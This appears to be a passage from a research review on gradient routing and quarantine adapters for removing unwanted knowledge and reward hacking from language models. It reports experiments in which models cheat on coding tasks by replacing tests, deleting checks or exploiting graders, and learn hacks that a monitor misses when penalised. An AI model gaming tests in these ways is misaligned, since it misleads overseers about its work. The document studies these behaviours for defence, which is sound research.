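The gradient-routed agent had a diamond module, a ghost module and a gate that mixed them. When the agent reached a square under oversight, only the module matching that square was updated, and the gate learned to favour that module. All other episodes updated the network normally. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module. With oversight on as little as 1% of squares, it did better than ordinary training or filtering. At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight.

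The environment is very simple, and the method worked partly because the agent could still act sensibly with one module switched off. Cloud and colleagues point out that agents won't always be able to do this.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Masking a neuron's gradient has two drawbacks. It stops that gradient from reaching earlier layers, which changes their updates too. The neuron's outgoing weights also still update, because their gradient depends on the error in the next layer, not on the gradient that the mask removed.

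In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems by calculating all the gradients normally and then setting the gradients for the main model's weights to zero. They call this Selective Gradient Masking. On some examples, they also train the main model without the quarantine region so that it can work alone later.

| Training example | Prediction uses | Update changes |
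|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Quarantine region only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Everything |
| Labelled as safe | Main model only | Main model only |

Their cleanest test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The quarantine region was 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden neurons in each layer. They left varying shares of the Spanish stories unlabelled and measured how much Spanish leaked into the main model.

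When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the training data included 144 million such tokens. After removal, the main model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 0.965/144, or 0.7%. With filtering, it would be 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every example the filter misses. Leakage in the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

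These labels were missing at random, so the labelled and unlabelled Spanish were alike. A monitor that consistently misses one kind of bad behaviour is a harder case. Shilov and colleagues also varied how often English stories were mistakenly labelled as Spanish. Across most combinations of missed and false labels, their method removed more Spanish than filtering did, but it usually left the main model worse at predicting English.

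A second experiment removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The table expresses lost ability as lost training compute. A value of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less compute. The strict filter removed articles on biology and on the related subjects, which are medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

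| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers arise because the compute freed by filtering was used to train on more general articles. The penalty from masking was about 5% on general knowledge, but much larger on subjects close to the one removed. The removal was hard to reverse. Relearning biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering. It took 50 steps after a standard method that suppresses knowledge once training is finished.

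### Larger models with several removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could then keep the virology module for approved researchers and remove it for everyone else.

The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With complete labels, removing a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. A simpler method, which trained a model on the filtered data, froze it and added one LoRA adapter per subject, also performed about as well as filtering. There is therefore no strong reason to prefer routing when labels are complete, although the routed modules worked together better than the adapters when the researchers switched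 on several at once.

With half the labels missing, the routed model had as much knowledge of the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering or separate adapters. Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption but say nobody has directly tested this explanation in their setting.

### Routing reward hacks into an adapter

These language models were all trained from scratch. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to fine-tuning, which is much closer to the side-module recipe. They freeze a pretrained model and add a main adapter and a quarantine adapter. During reinforcement learning, both adapters are active while the model generates answers, and a monitor checks the answers for reward hacking.

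Each answer updates both adapters unless the monitor flags it, in which case it updates only the quarantine adapter, at double strength. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty. The main adapter also trains by itself on a separate set of tasks, in steps called anchor updates.

The monitor never changes the reward. This matters because a model that loses reward for detected hacks can learn to use undetected ones.

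The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it had to solve in code. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the check that it used each number once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

With a penalty for flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the check in about 26% of its answers. With routing, it replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers during training. After the researchers removed the quarantine adapter, it cheated in 1.6% of its answers, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. It also solved 79% of the puzzles in a version where cheating was impossible, up from 60%. Two adapters without routing gave similar puzzle performance, but the model still cheated in about 22% of its answers after they removed one.

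This is good evidence that the method works on this task, but weak evidence for absorption, because there was hardly any undetected cheating to absorb. The undetected kinds of cheating never became common in training, probably because the model already earned full reward by replacing the test. In a version where only half the puzzles allowed cheating, an inoculation prompt worked as well as routing.

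Six smaller environments are more informative because undetected hacks kept appearing throughout training in some of them. In one, a 135-million-parameter model answered simple questions, some of which gave extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detected "actually" but not "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to use "indeed", while routing removed nearly all uses of both words.

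Routing can fail when the monitor catches too little. In an arithmetic environment that rewarded the same words, Ward and colleagues swapped the words the monitor caught with those it missed. The final model then hacked about 60% of the time. Routing did better when the monitor missed detectable hacks at random. It often reduced hacking a lot even when the monitor flagged only 10% of them, although the model often learned less of the real task than with a penalty.

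The method also fails if the model finds a hack for every prompt, because the main adapter then has no honest answers from which to learn the task. This happened in one sorting environment because the model couldn't distinguish the prompts that allowed the hack from those that didn't. A penalty worked slightly better there because it encouraged the model to try honest answers.

### A direct comparison with a frozen adapter

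Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings showed reward hacking, and one in five of those had a label. For comparison, they trained an inoculation adapter on the labelled hacks, froze it and trained a main adapter on everything else.

The models were tested on 99 new tasks with an instruction to exploit the grader. The routed model never did so, but the model trained with the frozen adapter sometimes did. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each exploited the grader about 30% of the time, and the model with two adapters but no routing did so about 80% of the time. Without the instruction, the rate was below about 5% for most methods, and the routed model solved fewer tasks honestly than the model with two unrouted adapters. Each method had only one training run.

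A hacking rate of zero is suspiciously good, because perfect filtering left the model's existing willingness to hack unchanged. Over-correction could explain the difference, since only about 44% of the unlabelled recordings showed hacking. If the quarantine adapter raised the probability of hacking to 90% on all of them, a model that originally hacked 30% of the time would end at about 4%, by the odds formula used earlier for prompts. Nobody has tested this explanation. Ward and colleagues warn that a model which won't hack even on request is failing to follow instructions.

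### Starting an adapter in the right direction

Routing still needs labels. In work that Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent, another researcher tried to do without labels on the training samples. The experiment used Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests.

The researcher wrote pairs of honest and cheating solutions and calculated the average difference in the model's activations between them, which gave a direction that should represent cheating. The first idea was to use this direction as a monitor. In an early test, it reduced cheating from 32% to 0%, but so did a direction for the difference between vampires and werewolves. The cheating examples in that test came from another model, so almost any meaningful direction could distinguish them from the model's own answers. In a corrected test, no direction obtained without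 labels was a good enough classifier.

The researcher then dropped the monitor and the mask, and used the cheating direction only to set the starting weights of a LoRA adapter. One half of the adapter started out pointing towards cheating and the other half away from it, so the first half might learn most of the cheating. After training, the model cheated at a rate of 0.529 with both halves attached and 0.195 with the first half removed.

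The control casts doubt on this interpretation. Reversing the direction should have put the cheating into the half that stayed, but the final model's cheating rate was only 0.22. Each evaluation used 32 prompts, so the difference between 0.195 and 0.22 is less than one prompt, and the evidence that the direction mattered is weak. The fall from 0.529 was also measured by removing half of one model's adapter, which could reduce cheating by weakening the model in general. After the removal, the model solved only 17% of the problems honestly.

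### Does the product-of-experts gradient explain absorption?

The second and third parts of the absorption hypothesis closely match the explanation for frozen modules, in which a smaller error leaves the main model less to learn. Ward and colleagues call this effect inoculation. They use "absorption" only for the further possibility that the quarantine region takes a larger share of the remaining update.

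A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the main model and the quarantine region each add to the log-odds of a hack, and training on unlabelled hacks continues until the combined model gives them a probability of 99%. The original model gives them 5%, so the log-odds must rise by 7.5. If the region has already learned enough from labelled hacks to raise the probability to 90%, only 2.4 of that increase remains. The main model's share of the remainder depends on how fast each part learns.

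| Quarantine region | Increase still to learn | Main model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, learns as fast as the main model | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Starts at 90%, frozen | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Starts at 90%, learns as fast as the main model | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Starts at 90%, learns nine times as fast | 2.4 | 0.24 |

The product-of-experts gradient explains the drop from 7.5 to 2.4. It also explains why a trainable region can protect the main model better than a frozen one, since whatever the region learns reduces the error for both the region and the main model. It doesn't explain why the region should learn faster.

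One possible reason is that weight updates change the output more when they act through strongly active neurons. The update to a neuron's outgoing weight is the error multiplied by the neuron's activation, so the resulting change in the output is proportional to the square of the activation. If training on labelled hacks has created a neuron in the region that responds to hacks three times as strongly as any neuron in the main model, updates to its outgoing weight change the output nine times as fast.

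The evidence for this further effect is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text mainly updated the quarantine region, relative to the size of its weights, even with no mask applied. Ward and colleagues found no strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests on their small environments. They take the routed model's advantage over the frozen adapter as a sign that inoculation by a fixed module is only part of the explanation. By the calculation above, though, a trainable region should have an advantage even if it learns no faster than the main model.

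The choice of adapter may matter here. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well than adapters with their own hidden neurons. Two LoRA adapters on the same layer add their changes to the same weight matrix:

$$W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$$

If each $\Delta$ could be any matrix, both would receive the same gradient on every unmasked example, whatever they had learned before, so they would learn at the same speed, as in the third row of the table. Restricting each $\Delta$ to low rank weakens this effect but may not remove it.

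None of this explains the first part of the hypothesis, that features learned from labelled examples also respond to unlabelled ones. Whether they do depends on how similarly the network represents the two sets of examples. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the quarantine adapter learned mainly to replace tests, but the model with the adapter attached also wrote the expected answers directly into its solutions to other programming problems. Its hack rate on those problems was 40%, compared with 12% for the original model. In four of five variants with less familiar prompts, however, the adapter had almost no effect on hacking.

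### Frozen modules and routing compared

| | Frozen side module | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Examples of the unwanted behaviour alone, from any source | Labels or a monitor for part of the training data |
| Removable part during main training | Stays fixed | Learns from labelled and unlabelled examples |
| Unlabelled bad examples | Main model learns whatever the module doesn't predict | Both parts learn, and the region may learn most of it |
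| Cost of removal | Wanted behaviour that depended on the module | Wanted behaviour that the region learned |
| Typical failure | Module fits too weakly, too strongly or not at all | Missed behaviour differs too much from labelled behaviour |
| Every example shows both traits | Worked in several tests | Labels on whole examples can't separate the traits |

Cloud and colleagues routed individual words in their language experiments, so a developer could try routing only the reckless words in the French sports data. That would require labels for words instead of answers, and whether an answer is reckless often depends on the whole sentence.

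A developer could also combine the two methods by first training the quarantine adapter on separate examples and then letting it keep learning under a mask. The informal attempt to keep training an inoculation adapter gave disappointing results, but it did not use a mask.

### Routing after pretraining

Cloud's group tried to use gradient routing to remove knowledge from already pretrained models, but couldn't get it to work. One of them suspected that once a model has formed representations of concepts, it is too late to separate them.

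Results from Ward's group show that routing can still stop a model from getting worse when it is applied after pretraining, but deleting an adapter can't remove anything from the frozen model underneath. On two other sets of programming problems, removing the quarantine adapter returned the hack rate to roughly the original model's level, 10% compared with 12% on one set and about 1% on the other.

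The low leakage in the Spanish test may also not carry over to emergent misalignment. That test started from a model that knew no Spanish, so a little leaked text taught it very little. A pretrained model that can already behave maliciously might need only a little leakage to start doing so.

### The cost in performance

The most common practical objection is that developers won't use a method that makes their models worse. Separate parts can't share what they learn as freely as a single network can, and earlier kinds of modular training never became popular.

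The original form of gradient routing made very inefficient use of training compute. When Shilov and colleagues applied it to Wikipedia, the finished model was about as good as one trained on filtered data for a fifth as long. Cloud's group thought a different way of masking might help, and one member put the chance of a much more stable and efficient version at about 40%. Selective Gradient Masking has since reduced the compute penalty on general knowledge to about 5%. The larger models that Roland and colleagues trained performed about as well on general data as models trained normally with the same compute, although the modules added some parameters.

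How much wanted skill is lost in fine-tuning depends more on the task. On the arithmetic puzzles, routing matched the best alternatives. In the smaller environments, the model often learned less of the real task with routing than with a penalty. Some of the wanted skill probably ended up in the quarantine adapter, because every unflagged answer updates both adapters.

Anchor updates reduce this loss by training the main adapter on its own. Without them, performance on the real task fell almost to zero in two of the six small environments, but it barely changed on the arithmetic puzzles. In supervised fine-tuning, anchor updates don't require perfectly clean data. For Qwen3-32B, Ward and colleagues used a random 1% of the unlabelled recordings, nearly half of which showed hacking. In reinforcement learning, hacks rewarded during anchor updates could become more common, so a developer needs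 tasks that the model can't hack or a penalty for hacks the monitor catches.
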